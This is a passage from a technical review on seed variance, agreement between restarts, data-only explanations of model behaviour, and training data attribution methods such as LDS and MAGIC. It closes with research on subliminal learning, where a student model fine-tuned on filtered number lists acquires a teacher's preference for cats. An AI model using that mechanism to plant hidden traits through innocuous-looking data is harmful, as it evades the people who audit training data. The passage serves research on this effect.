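One measure of agreement on errors is the share of the images one network gets wrong that a second network also gets wrong. If their errors were independent, this share would equal the second network's overall error rate. Another measure is how often the two networks choose the same wrong class for images that both get wrong. With ten classes, and all wrong answers equally likely, that would happen by chance one time in nine.

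Summers and Dinneen's figures put a lower limit on how many errors two networks share. Each network is wrong on about 10% of images, so their error rates add up to about 20%. The networks disagree on 10.7% of images, including every image that only one of them gets wrong, so those images contribute at most 10.7 points to the sum. At least 9.3 points must come from images that both get wrong, which the sum counts twice, so both are wrong on at least 4.65% of images. The other network therefore shares at least 46% of one network's errors, compared with 10% by chance.

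Two restarts share errors because some images are difficult for nearly every network. This is consistent with Jordan's finding that errors on different images are independent once each image has its own failure rate.

A network's accuracy also makes explanations of its behaviour look better than they are. Someone who always predicts the correct label for a 90% accurate network is right 90% of the time without explaining any of its mistakes. When restarts agree on 89.3% of cases, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is at most 94.5%, so even a perfect account of the mistakes could add no more than 4.5 percentage points. Anyone who claims to explain a network's errors should therefore report the score on those errors separately.

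Pliushch and colleagues warn that kappa can be misleadingly low when one outcome is much more common than the other. Their own measure divides the number of training images that every network gets right by the number that at least one gets right. For five networks trained on CIFAR-10, it rose well above its lower bound early in training, and the result was similar when the networks had different architectures. They also saw agreement when they assigned the training labels at random, whereas Hacohen and colleagues had found that the shared order of learning disappeared with shuffled labels. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so it is unclear which result is more general.

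### Disagreement as an estimate of error

In image classification, the share of images on which two restarts disagree is often close to the share that each gets wrong, although two networks with an error rate of 10% could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of images. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* on CIFAR-10 and two other collections of small images. When both networks had trained on the same data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. Researchers can therefore estimate a network's accuracy on new images without labelling them.

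The condition for this is that the restarts are well calibrated as a group. Suppose one collects all the images that 30% of restarts classify as cats. The group is calibrated if 30% of those images really are cats, and the same has to hold for every class and percentage. Let q_c be the share of restarts that choose class c for an image. The probability that two restarts disagree is

Σ q_c (1 − q_c)

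since the first chooses c with probability q_c and the second chooses something else with probability 1 − q_c. With calibration, the correct class is also c with probability q_c, so the same sum gives the probability that a restart is wrong. In effect, the correct label behaves like the answer of one more restart.

When two restarts disagree as often as each is wrong, one restart's answers predict the other's no better than the correct labels do. Summers and Dinneen's networks come close to this, with 10.7% disagreement and about 10% error. But the 50-layer ImageNet networks that Zhuang and colleagues trained were wrong on about 23.4% of images and disagreed on only 14.9%. They shared many mistakes, so estimating their error from their disagreement would have given a figure about 8.5 percentage points too low.

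Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error matters most. Checking the calibration on new data requires correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. The equality also doesn't predict how much restarts will agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that neither this work nor related studies give conditions under which independently trained networks agree.

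### What changes with size

Among small language models, restarts of the larger ones tend to agree more. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each token in a document receives from the whole model. They correlated each of fifty Pythia runs with the average of the other nine runs of the same size. Applying the formula for averages to these correlations gives approximate correlations between two single runs.

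| Weights | Correlation with the average of nine other runs | Implied correlation with one other run |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 31 million | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 70 million | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 160 million | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 410 million | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Maiorca and colleagues also measured the correlation between pairs directly for the largest size, and it was again 0.90. The increase seems to level off at 160 million weights, although the two failed runs may have lowered the last figure. Attention is internal to the network, so the correlation between outputs could differ.

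*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) gives some reason to expect such a trend. It reports that the variance due to starting weights falls in inverse proportion to a network's width. If a network's seed variance equals the variance due to the data, its ceiling is 0.50. Doubling the width would raise the ceiling to 0.67, and doubling it again would raise it to 0.80, if the variance due to the data stayed the same. Networks of different widths made nearly the same individual predictions throughout training on a simple image task, but on ImageNet and language modelling the differences grew as training continued. Averaging several narrow networks removed the variance due to their starting weights but did not match one wide network, so width also changes the mean run.

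Larger models are also more accurate, which raises the raw agreement between restarts on answers even if the restarts share no more of their mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how agreement on errors changes with the size of a language model.

Researchers have published few restarts of models with more than 410 million weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Their accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order stayed fixed, though scores on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag were relatively stable. Some of that variation may be luck with particular questions, as it was for Jordan's networks. The largest set appears to be the ten models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which use the 7-billion-weight architecture of Meta's Llama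 2. Each trained on 210 billion tokens, according to van der Wal and colleagues, but the models are not public, so outsiders cannot choose a behaviour and test how closely the models agree on it.

No developer appears to have published repeated pretraining runs of a frontier model. The main obstacle is the price. Even researchers who work with much smaller models often use only one seed. *SPICE* (2026), which tests a method for training on several machines, reports single runs of models with 134 million and 551 million weights and explains that the computing budget went into tuning the settings instead.

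*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a large model's score moves between the last few checkpoints of one run, which takes less compute than restarts. This may be useful for judging whether a benchmark is noisy, but it cannot replace restarts. Neighbouring checkpoints share their starting weights and nearly all of their training history, so they also share whatever the run learned by chance. In PolyPythias, a model's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers later in training, while its agreement with other seeds stayed at about 0.5.

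We can still learn about the general course of training from small models. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other information from the models' internal activity. The classifiers' results rose and fell in much the same way at every model size, with correlations between sizes of 0.94 to 0.99. However, these figures describe broad abilities. A frontier model could follow the same course and still have a lower or higher ceiling for one particular answer.

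### Different neurons, similar outputs

Restarts can produce similar outputs with different internal parts. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. An explanation of a behaviour in terms of particular neurons may therefore apply to only one restart. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that disabling the shared neurons significantly changed the models' predictions. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for matching attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between a head and its best match in another restart was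 about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers matched less well in deeper models, but training with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, improved the match. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, was much more similar across restarts than the heads were.

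## How close data statistics come to the ceiling

Actual data-only explanations can fall far short of the ceiling. Most of those tried on language models use n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens or words. Researchers count how often each sequence occurs in the training text and predict that the model will continue a passage as the text usually does.

### Predicting a token by counting

Nguyen built a large family of such rules. For each token in the context, a rule does one of three things: it keeps the token, drops it, or marginalises it, which means that any token may stand in its place. A program then finds every passage in the training text that fits the resulting pattern and counts what comes next:

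probability of token t = matches followed by t / all matches

Suppose the context is "the tired dog" and the rules differ only in how they treat "tired". With invented counts, their predictions for "slept" might be:

| Treatment of "tired" | Pattern | Matches | Followed by "slept" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | the tired dog | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Drop | the dog | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Marginalise | the (any token) dog | 400 | 20 | 5% |

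The three options loosely imitate attention. A model may attend to a word, ignore it, or treat it like other words that could fill the same place, such as "furry" or "brown". Applying these options to up to seven tokens of context produces the 378 rules.

Nguyen tested the rules on two main models. One has 160 million weights and was trained for four passes on TinyStories, 480 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-4. The other has 1.4 billion weights and was trained for one pass on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. On new text, the closest rule and the model had the same top token 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. (The 78% given earlier for TinyStories uses a different measure of which rule is closest.) The rules sometimes reproduced the models' mistakes. One story continues "Roxy loved to" with "climb", but the model predicted "play", and so did the closest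 rule, which matched a full stop, then any token, then "loved to".

A set of rules could trivially match every top token if it had one rule for each token in the vocabulary that always predicts that token. Nguyen therefore also measured the distance between the model's full list of probabilities and each rule's. On TinyStories, the average variational distance to the closest rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. Rules that always predict one token could not come that close in general, because they are at least 0.5 away from a model that gives two tokens equal probability.

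Scores like 79% and 68% are not seed-blind, because a program chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. The data-only scores come from back-off, a single fixed rule that looks up the longest match. It scored 57% on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia.

Nguyen does not report how often two runs choose the same top token, which would put a range on the ceiling, but the models' accuracy gives a lower bound. The real next token in a new story does not depend on the network's seed, so using it to predict the network's top choice cannot do better on average than the best seed-blind prediction. The TinyStories model chose the real next token 69.6% of the time, so the ceiling must be at least about that high if other runs are similarly accurate.

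| Text | Back-off rule | Least possible ceiling | Rule chosen after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 56.7% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
| Wikipedia | 43.9% | 54.9% | 67.7% |

The back-off rule is thus at least 13 points below the ceiling on TinyStories and 11 on Wikipedia. A better n-gram method would probably close some of this gap. Older language technology used n-gram models that blend long and short matches, but Nguyen left these models out for simplicity.

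Much of the difficulty is in knowing which part of the context matters. On Wikipedia, the back-off rule scored 44% whether it could use four tokens or seven, probably because many long matches occur only a few times in the training text and are poor guides. When the program could choose a rule for each token, the same extra context raised the score from 54% to 65%. Some of that rise may come from fitting chance features of the one network. Choosing the rule for each token using four runs and scoring it on a fifth would show how much. That score would be seed-blind, although it would still depend on trained networks as well as the text.

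### Whether stable predictions are simple

Nguyen's most interesting claim is that where restarts agree, a simple rule usually describes their predictions. The claim is based on five runs of the 160-million-weight model on TinyStories, from which Nguyen computed two quantities for each context. The "model variance" is the average variational distance between the predictions of two different runs. The "optimal rule distance" is the average distance from the five runs' predictions to those of the single rule that minimises this average.

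The contexts were about 6,000 seven-token passages from the training stories, chosen to include both rare and common ones. Nguyen used only the eight rules that keep the last n tokens and ignore everything earlier, with n from zero to seven. When model variance was low, the optimal rule distance tended to be low too.

The converse is, as Nguyen puts it, "a given", because no fixed rule can be closer to the runs on average than half the distance between them. A graph of the two quantities would therefore tend to slope upwards even if the rules were poor, so the slope alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence comes from the contexts where the runs agree. If the runs are only 0.04 apart, the best rule could be anywhere from 0.02 to nearly 1 away from them, and Nguyen found that it was usually close.

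This is unsurprising for common contexts, because training pushes a network's predictions towards the ratios in the text, and every run has many chances to learn those ratios when a passage occurs thousands of times. But the runs also agreed on some rare passages, often on a prediction far from the full seven-token rule's. Most of these exceptions disappeared once Nguyen allowed rules that use fewer tokens, apparently because all five networks had relied on the same shorter part of the passage.

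The choice of rule probably doesn't explain this result. Choosing among eight rules can convey at most three bits about the networks, and each choice had to suit all five runs. The pattern also held for the 691 two-token openings of stories, with only three rules to choose from, and for six-token passages from Wikipedia.

There are two reasons for caution. The runs differed only in the order of their data, so some of their agreement may come from their shared starting weights. The models also saw only seven tokens at a time, as many as the rules could use. Given a whole story, five networks might all predict "Roxy" because the name appeared three sentences earlier, and no seven-token rule could describe that. Nguyen suggests that stable predictions in general are likely to follow from some statistic of the data, perhaps one involving categories of words instead of particular tokens. Even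 so, the shortest description of how the data lead to a stable prediction could be very complicated.

### Three heuristics and the 98% figure

Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the log-probability that a model gives to the next word of a real sentence. They used three heuristics:

- **Frequency:** how common the word is in the training text.
- **5-gram probability:** how often the word follows the previous four words. If the five-word sequence never occurs, the calculation drops the earliest word and multiplies the result by 0.4, and repeats this until it finds a match.
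- **Similarity:** how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. A program called fastText represents each word as a list of numbers, and the calculation compares the word's list with an average of the lists for the earlier words.

They combined these heuristics in a linear regression, which finds the best weight for each one plus a constant. They fitted a separate regression to each of 1,418 model instances, where an instance is one network at one point in its training. The networks had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and some used Mamba or RWKV, two architectures that are not transformers. The regressions used about 78,000 words, in sentences that did not occur in any of the models' training text.

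The heuristics explained the most variance in log-probability early in training, when predictions depended most on overall word frequency. At this peak they explained 86% to 98% of it, depending on the model. Fehlauer and colleagues found restarts to be most alike at about the same stage, because networks at that point use little more than word frequency. The variance explained then dropped sharply and levelled off, remaining above 50% in fully trained networks. It fell furthest in the largest ones.

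These scores are not strictly seed-blind, because Michaelov and colleagues fitted each regression to the log-probabilities of the same network it was meant to explain. The regressions fit almost as well on about 39,000 further words, but this check used the same networks. A seed-blind test would fit the regression to one restart and apply it to another. The scores would probably fall only slightly, since each regression has only four fitted numbers and these were nearly identical across seeds.

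It is less clear that the heuristics explain a model's behaviour by the particular data it was trained on. The word meanings came from Wikipedia or a general web crawl. When Michaelov and colleagues counted n-grams in a different body of text from the model's training data, the fit hardly changed. The regressions seem mostly to capture facts about English that any large collection of text would supply, so they would be little use for explaining a strange answer that a model learned from a few unusual documents.

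The ceiling can be estimated for the 18 small models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves, with six seeds for each of three architectures. All 18 were trained on the same text, about two billion tokens, but the seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. From step 80 until training ended at step 4,000, the log-probabilities of any two models correlated at 0.93 or more, even if their architectures differed. The ceiling was therefore at least about 93% of the variance, even for an explanation that had to work for all three architectures.

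The 98% and this 93% are not directly comparable, because the 98% is the best score for any model at any time, and the 93% is the lowest correlation for 18 particular models. Michaelov and colleagues plot the regressions' fit for those 18 but give no figures, except to say that it exceeds 50% after the earliest steps. Published results on restarts of other models don't provide the ceiling either. For PolyPythias, researchers have reported agreement in chosen answers, KL divergence and attention, none of which is a ceiling for log-probabilities. The PolyPythias models are public, so anyone could compute that ceiling by correlating the ten restarts' log-probabilities on the same words.

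The 93% would probably be lower without the differences between common and rare words. Suppose word frequency accounts for 70% of the variance in log-probability, other patterns shared by all restarts for 23%, and the seed for 7%. The ceiling is then 93%. Among words of equal frequency, only the 23% and the 7% remain, so the ceiling falls to 23/30, or 77%. Someone who wants to explain how a model uses context should therefore remove the effect of frequency before computing the score and the ceiling.

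The results for large models raise doubt about how far Nguyen's claim extends. Among small models, the larger ones tend to agree more closely across restarts, yet the three heuristics fit the largest models worst. If the trend in agreement continues, large models make many predictions that are stable across restarts but not explained by simple heuristics. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the largest models were already doing better on standard tests as the fit declined, which suggests that they had learned to use more complex cues. Nguyen found that the fit changed little with size. Going from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights raised a Wikipedia model's accuracy from 50% to 55%, while its match with the closest rules rose only from 64% to 65%. But those rules were chosen afresh for every token, which makes it easier for them to match a model as it changes.

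### Simple statistics come first

The heuristics may do best early in training because networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, called this the distributional simplicity bias. They trained image classifiers on artificial data that matched only the simpler statistics of the real images. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real images as networks trained on them.

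Belrose and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an input is a single number with mean m, variance V and third central moment S, which measures how lopsided its distribution is. If L is the loss as a function of the input, a Taylor expansion gives

average loss = L(m) + ½ L″(m) V + ⅙ L‴(m) S + …

Each term combines one statistic of the data with the network's sensitivity to it. The fractions shrink quickly, so the first few terms probably dominate at the start of training. As the network learns, its sensitivities come to match the data and the later terms grow, roughly in order. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because it assumes that the sensitivities behave reasonably.

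They tested the idea by training classifiers on ordinary images and editing the test images. One edit changes each pixel separately. For example, if a pixel's value is higher than its value in 80% of the dog photographs, the program replaces it with the value that is higher than in 80% of the goldfish photographs. This edit gave the Pekinese in the earlier example its reddish fur. A stronger edit also changes how pairs of pixels vary together, while altering the picture as little as possible. If a network relies on these statistics, it should label the edited dog a goldfish.

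With ten classes, random guessing would pick the new class 10% of the time, and a network unaffected by the edit would almost never pick it. About 1,000 steps into training, one network assigned more than 40% of the images with the stronger edit to the new class. By the end of training, at about 65,000 steps, that share had fallen, often to below 10%. In a second test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that had the right averages and pairwise statistics for a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The images based on CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or birds to a person, but networks classified many of them correctly early in training. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only the averages.

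Language models followed a similar course at first. Belrose and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on text generated only from the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs. The loss reached its low point earlier in training on the single-token text than on the pair text, then rose on both as the models fitted real language more closely. Unlike the image classifiers, the larger language models later improved again on both, apparently because they had learned to pick up patterns from their context. Nguyen saw the same order in the rules that best described a model. The model's predictions eventually moved away from rules that used four or fewer tokens of context but kept approaching those that used six or seven.

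The random seed had very little effect on these learning curves, so one can predict from the data which kinds of statistic a network will learn early, whatever its seed. The ceiling could still be well below 1, because each curve is an average over many inputs and can hide differences between networks on particular passages.

Later work mostly supports the bias. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) works through a small example, a perceptron that first uses means and variances and then improves further by using third-order statistics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, treats the bias as established.

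However, networks learn more from their data than simple statistics. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) trained language models on an artificial language of interleaved brackets before training them on English, and found that this helped them learn English. Replacing the artificial language with random text that had the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples always worked less well. An explanation based only on frequencies up to triples makes the same prediction for the bracket language and for random text with the same triple frequencies, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. In this case, the missing part of the explanation is in the data, but short n-grams don't capture it.

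### How to read the gap

Suppose a statistic of the data explains 55% of the variance in a network's behaviour and the ceiling is 85%. Another 30% of the variance is the same in every restart, but the statistic does not explain it, and the remaining 15% depends on the seed. The statistic explains 55/85, or about 65%, of the variance that could be predicted without knowing the seed.

Two restarts are enough to estimate the middle part and to look for its cause. Subtract the prediction g from each run's output on every input. What is left is

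f₁ − g = (μ − g) + chance in run 1

f₂ − g = (μ − g) + chance in run 2

The chance parts are independent, so the covariance of the two remainders across inputs is the variance of μ − g, which is 0.30 of the total in the example. Their correlation is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.15), or 0.67. A correlation near zero would mean the statistic had reached the ceiling, apart from any constant error. If the correlation is high, the inputs where both remainders are large and have the same sign show where the explanation fails. If these inputs were mostly names from earlier in a story, for instance, a statistic that tracks names would be the next to try.

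A statistic may score below the ceiling even if no better statistic exists, because the behaviour that restarts share may come from their training recipe or have no simple description. The size of the gap is also uncertain when the ceiling is estimated from a few runs. A score of 0.75 with an estimated ceiling of 0.80 could be close to the true ceiling or well below it.

Maiorca and colleagues compared how much attention 67 language models gave each token in the same documents. The models came from many laboratories and differed in data, size and architecture, but on average each correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66. The corresponding figure for the ten restarts of the largest PolyPythias model, which serves as a ceiling, was 0.94. Models that differed in nearly everything therefore correlated only about 0.07 less than models that differed only in their seed. However, most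 of the 67 models are larger than the restarted one, so their own ceilings may be higher.

Once a statistic reaches the ceiling, only information about the particular network can improve the prediction further. The network's answers to some questions can help predict its answers to others, so examining its weights may not be necessary. For example, a classifier's labels for a few photographs of animals with cat-like ears and dog-like fur may show which feature it relies on, and therefore how it will label thousands of similar pictures.

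A score clearly above the ceiling usually means the explanation used the network's own outputs or the estimated ceiling is too low. Even a score at the ceiling would not prove that the statistic causes the behaviour. Word frequency, for example, is related to many other properties of a text, and a model may be responding to one of those instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the strongest evidence would come from changing the training data in a controlled way, which researchers seldom do at a realistic scale because of the cost.

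## Predicting what a change in the data will do

Word frequency explains much of why a language model assigns one word a higher probability than another, but it is little help to a developer who wants to know how deleting a website from the training text would change a particular output.

The ceiling has the same form for both tasks, but the signal changes from the variance of the mean run across passages to its variance on one passage across versions of the training set, which is usually far smaller. Suppose the variance of a model's log-probabilities is 9 across passages, 0.01 across versions of the training set and 0.05 across seeds. The ceiling is then 9/9.05, or 99%, for differences between passages, but only 0.01/0.06, or 17%, for the effect of changing the data.

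### Data, seed and interaction

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains networks on three versions of a text, using the same three seeds for each, and asks every network many times whether the seahorse emoji exists. The table gives invented percentages of "yes" replies.

| Training text | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81 | 64 | 65 | 70 |
| Without forum posts | 49 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
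| Without forum posts or social media | 35 | 36 | 19 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

Each result is a sum of four parts:

f(D, s) = m + a(D) + b(s) + c(D, s)

Here m is the overall average, a(D) is the average effect of training set D, and b(s) is the average effect of seed s. The interaction, c(D, s), is whatever that particular combination of data and seed adds to these. For the full text with seed 1, 81 = 50 + 20 + 5 + 6. If these nine networks were the only possible ones, the text would contribute 267 to the variance, the seed 17 and the interaction 24, or 87%, 5% and 8% of the total.

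Removing the forum posts lowers the percentage by 20 points on average, but by 32 points with seed 1 and by 14 with each of the other seeds. These differences come from the interaction between seed and data. A seed's average effect cancels out when the two networks being compared share that seed, but adds to the noise when their seeds differ.

### Testing predictions by retraining

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. Most give every example a score and predict the effect of removing several examples by adding their scores. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how the output would change if an example counted slightly less during training.

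The simplest test is to remove one example, retrain, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine methods this way in *dattri*, a software library for attribution. All nine did better than chance for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, but none did for neural networks. Seed variance may be part of the reason, because removing one example from a neural network's training set may change the output far less than a new seed does. Logistic regression avoids this problem because it normally has a single best solution, which every restart reaches.

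A more common test today, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), removes many examples at once, which produces a larger effect:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually containing half of it.
2. Train several networks on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on a test input.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This is the predicted output.
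4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, then average it over many test inputs.

On this test, six of the nine methods did better than chance for neural networks. TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, did best.

Averaging over a few seeds leaves some noise in the actual outputs, which lowers the score of even a perfect method. Let F(S) be the mean run's output after training on subset S, with variance σ_F² across subsets, and let σ_ε² be the seed variance. The average of R runs has variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R across subsets. The noise does not change the average's covariance with a prediction g made without those runs' seeds, so

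correlation of g with the average of R runs = (correlation of g with F) / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² is the noise-to-signal ratio. The factor 1/√(1 + λ/R) is called attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904. With a single run and a perfect prediction of F, the correlation is 1/√(1 + λ). This is the earlier limit √ρ, with training sets in place of inputs.

### How large the noise is

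Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated λ from three collections of retrained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on 300 random halves of the data with 40 seeds per half, or 12,000 networks in all. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each with 400 random halves and 20 seeds per half.

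The table gives the median λ over the test inputs, followed by the correlation that a perfect prediction of the mean run would reach.

| Task | Median λ | With one run | With the average of 5 runs | With the average of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

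On CIFAR-10, therefore, someone who knew exactly how each training set affects the average network could explain only 23% of the variance in a single network's output. For BERT the figure is 84%, and for GPT-2 it is 72%. (Rank correlations would be slightly lower than those in the table, for example 0.46 instead of 0.48.)

The image networks started from random weights, while all the BERT and GPT-2 runs started from a pretrained model, so the seeds in those runs changed only the fine-tuning. The figures therefore don't show that language models are less sensitive to the seed than image networks. The GPT-2 figure also leaves out part of the noise. That experiment used the same 20 seeds for every subset, and Vary and colleagues subtracted each seed's average before computing λ, which left only the interaction between seed and subset. In the seahorse example, this method would give a λ of 0.09,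 while using new seeds for every training set would give 0.15.

The ratio also depends on how much data one removes. If the effects of individual examples add up, the variance across random subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data kept. That product is 0.25 when α is 50% and about 0.01 when α is 99%. If the seed variance stayed the same, keeping 99% of the data instead of half would raise λ for the CIFAR-10 networks from 3.43 to about 87, and a perfect prediction of the mean run would correlate with single networks at 0.11. So for small changes to the data, the seed can easily matter more than the change. Deleting a whole website may have a larger effect than deleting the same number of random pages, because its pages may all push an output in the same direction.

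### Correcting the score with two seeds

Averaging over more seeds reduces the attenuation, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Vary and colleagues instead train as few as two networks on each subset. They estimate the seed variance from the differences within each pair and subtract its contribution, much as one does when estimating a ceiling.

Suppose the two-run averages have a variance of 5 across subsets, the estimated seed variance is 6, and an attribution method correlates with the averages at 0.30. Averaging two runs halves the seed variance to 3, so the variance across subsets without seed noise is 5 − 3 = 2. The corrected correlation is 0.30 × √(5/2), or about 0.47.

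On CIFAR-10, this correction removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds. It also has a better proven error bound than plain averaging when the budget is large. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many training runs with plain averaging, even with the best choice of R, but only four times as many with the correction.

Most published scores come from only a few seeds and are therefore attenuated. To compare a new score with a five-seed score, one can correct the new score for attenuation and then divide it by √(1 + λ/5), which restores the attenuation expected with five seeds. Vary and colleagues found that two seeds per subset reproduced five-seed scores with the same accuracy, using two to five times fewer training runs.

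The predictions are noisy too, because attribution methods usually compute their scores from one trained network, and some of that network's features are due to chance. Averaging the scores from several networks reduces this noise, just as averaging the outputs of several retrained networks reduces the noise in those outputs.

A corrected score measures how well a method predicts the average result across runs, not the result of a single network. On CIFAR-10, if a method had a corrected correlation of 0.90, its predictions would correlate with the results of individual new networks at only about 0.43.

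### Varying data and seed together

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, fine-tuned an agent with 35 billion weights that operates websites by looking at screenshots. On copies of three commercial websites, they tried to teach it to stop after placing an order, to fill in the correct field of a form, and to click a filter for remote jobs. They trained it with every combination of three sets of data and eight seeds. Each set of data came from a new batch of the agent's own attempts. They then measured how often the agent took the right action on screens from other attempts.

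They report standard deviations for each source of variation. Squaring these gives the following shares of the variance:

| Lesson | Training data | Average effect of the seed | Remaining variation between runs | Test screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping after an order | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Filling in the correct field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Clicking the filter | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

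Sahu and Pandey conclude that the seed is never the main source of variation. This is true of the seed's average effect, which measures whether a seed that does well with one set of data also does well with the others, but restarts can still disagree. There is little reason to expect a seed's advantage to carry over from one set of data to another. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount can produce a very different network, so changing the data could easily undo that advantage.

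The differences between restarts would then appear in the remaining variation, which includes the interaction between data and seed and hardware effects. Separating the interaction from the hardware effects would require training more than once with the same data and seed. A related test on the filter task suggests that the remaining variation is large. The same configuration produced an agent that clicked correctly 5% of the time and, when retrained, one that did so 86% of the time.

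To find the ceiling for a new run, one should therefore add the seed's average effect to the remaining variation. Without the test screens, λ is then about 3.7 for stopping, 2.1 for the form and 0.9 for the filter. A perfect prediction from the data would correlate with single runs at about 0.46, 0.57 and 0.72 respectively. These figures are rough because three sets of data are far too few to estimate a variance well.

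The spread of the results also depends on how researchers vary the data. On the filter task, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18 when Sahu and Pandey drew samples from a single batch of attempts instead of collecting new batches.

### Predicting one particular network

A developer who finds a strange answer in a finished model may care more about that model than about the average restart. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this problem single-model attribution. It fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so that the output depends only on the data. Because the prediction uses the run's own seed, the ceiling set by differences between restarts does not apply, and the prediction could in principle be perfect.

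MAGIC gives each training example i an importance wᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is removed. It calculates how the output f would respond to a tiny change in each importance, and uses these derivatives to predict the effect of larger changes:

predicted output = f(all examples) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ

Earlier methods only approximate these derivatives for neural networks. MAGIC computes them exactly by working backwards from the finished network to the first training step. Removing an example by setting its importance to zero also keeps every other example in its original place in the training order.

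Ilyas and Engstrom retrained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 after removing random sets of 1% of the images. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. If the retraining had used new seeds, even a perfect prediction of the mean run would have correlated with individual networks at only about 0.11, by the rough calculation above. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when as much as 20% of the data was removed, because the derivatives describe only small changes well.

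MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in the importance of an example have a roughly proportional effect on the output. Many ordinary training recipes are not smooth and have to be adjusted. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting weights. This fits with the finding by Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive to small perturbations at the very start of training, but it prevents MAGIC from accounting for the data used in those steps. Analysing many outputs also takes a lot of computing, since each one requires three to five times as much as training the network.

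In the seahorse example, a perfect single-model method would predict that removing the forum posts lowers the percentage by 32 points for seed 1, and its predictions for all three seeds would average 20 points. Someone investigating the network from seed 1 needs the 32-point prediction, while the average is more useful for deciding what to leave out of the next model's training text. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that one can compute the average from single-model predictions but can't recover a single model's prediction from the average.

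### When the effect of data depends on the starting weights

The clearest known interaction between data and starting weights is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Willison's example of a model learning to prefer owls from lists of numbers came from their research.

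*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats, and then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

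In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its replies. A student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers named them in 2.9%, and a student trained on the cat-loving teacher's numbers named them in 91.1%.

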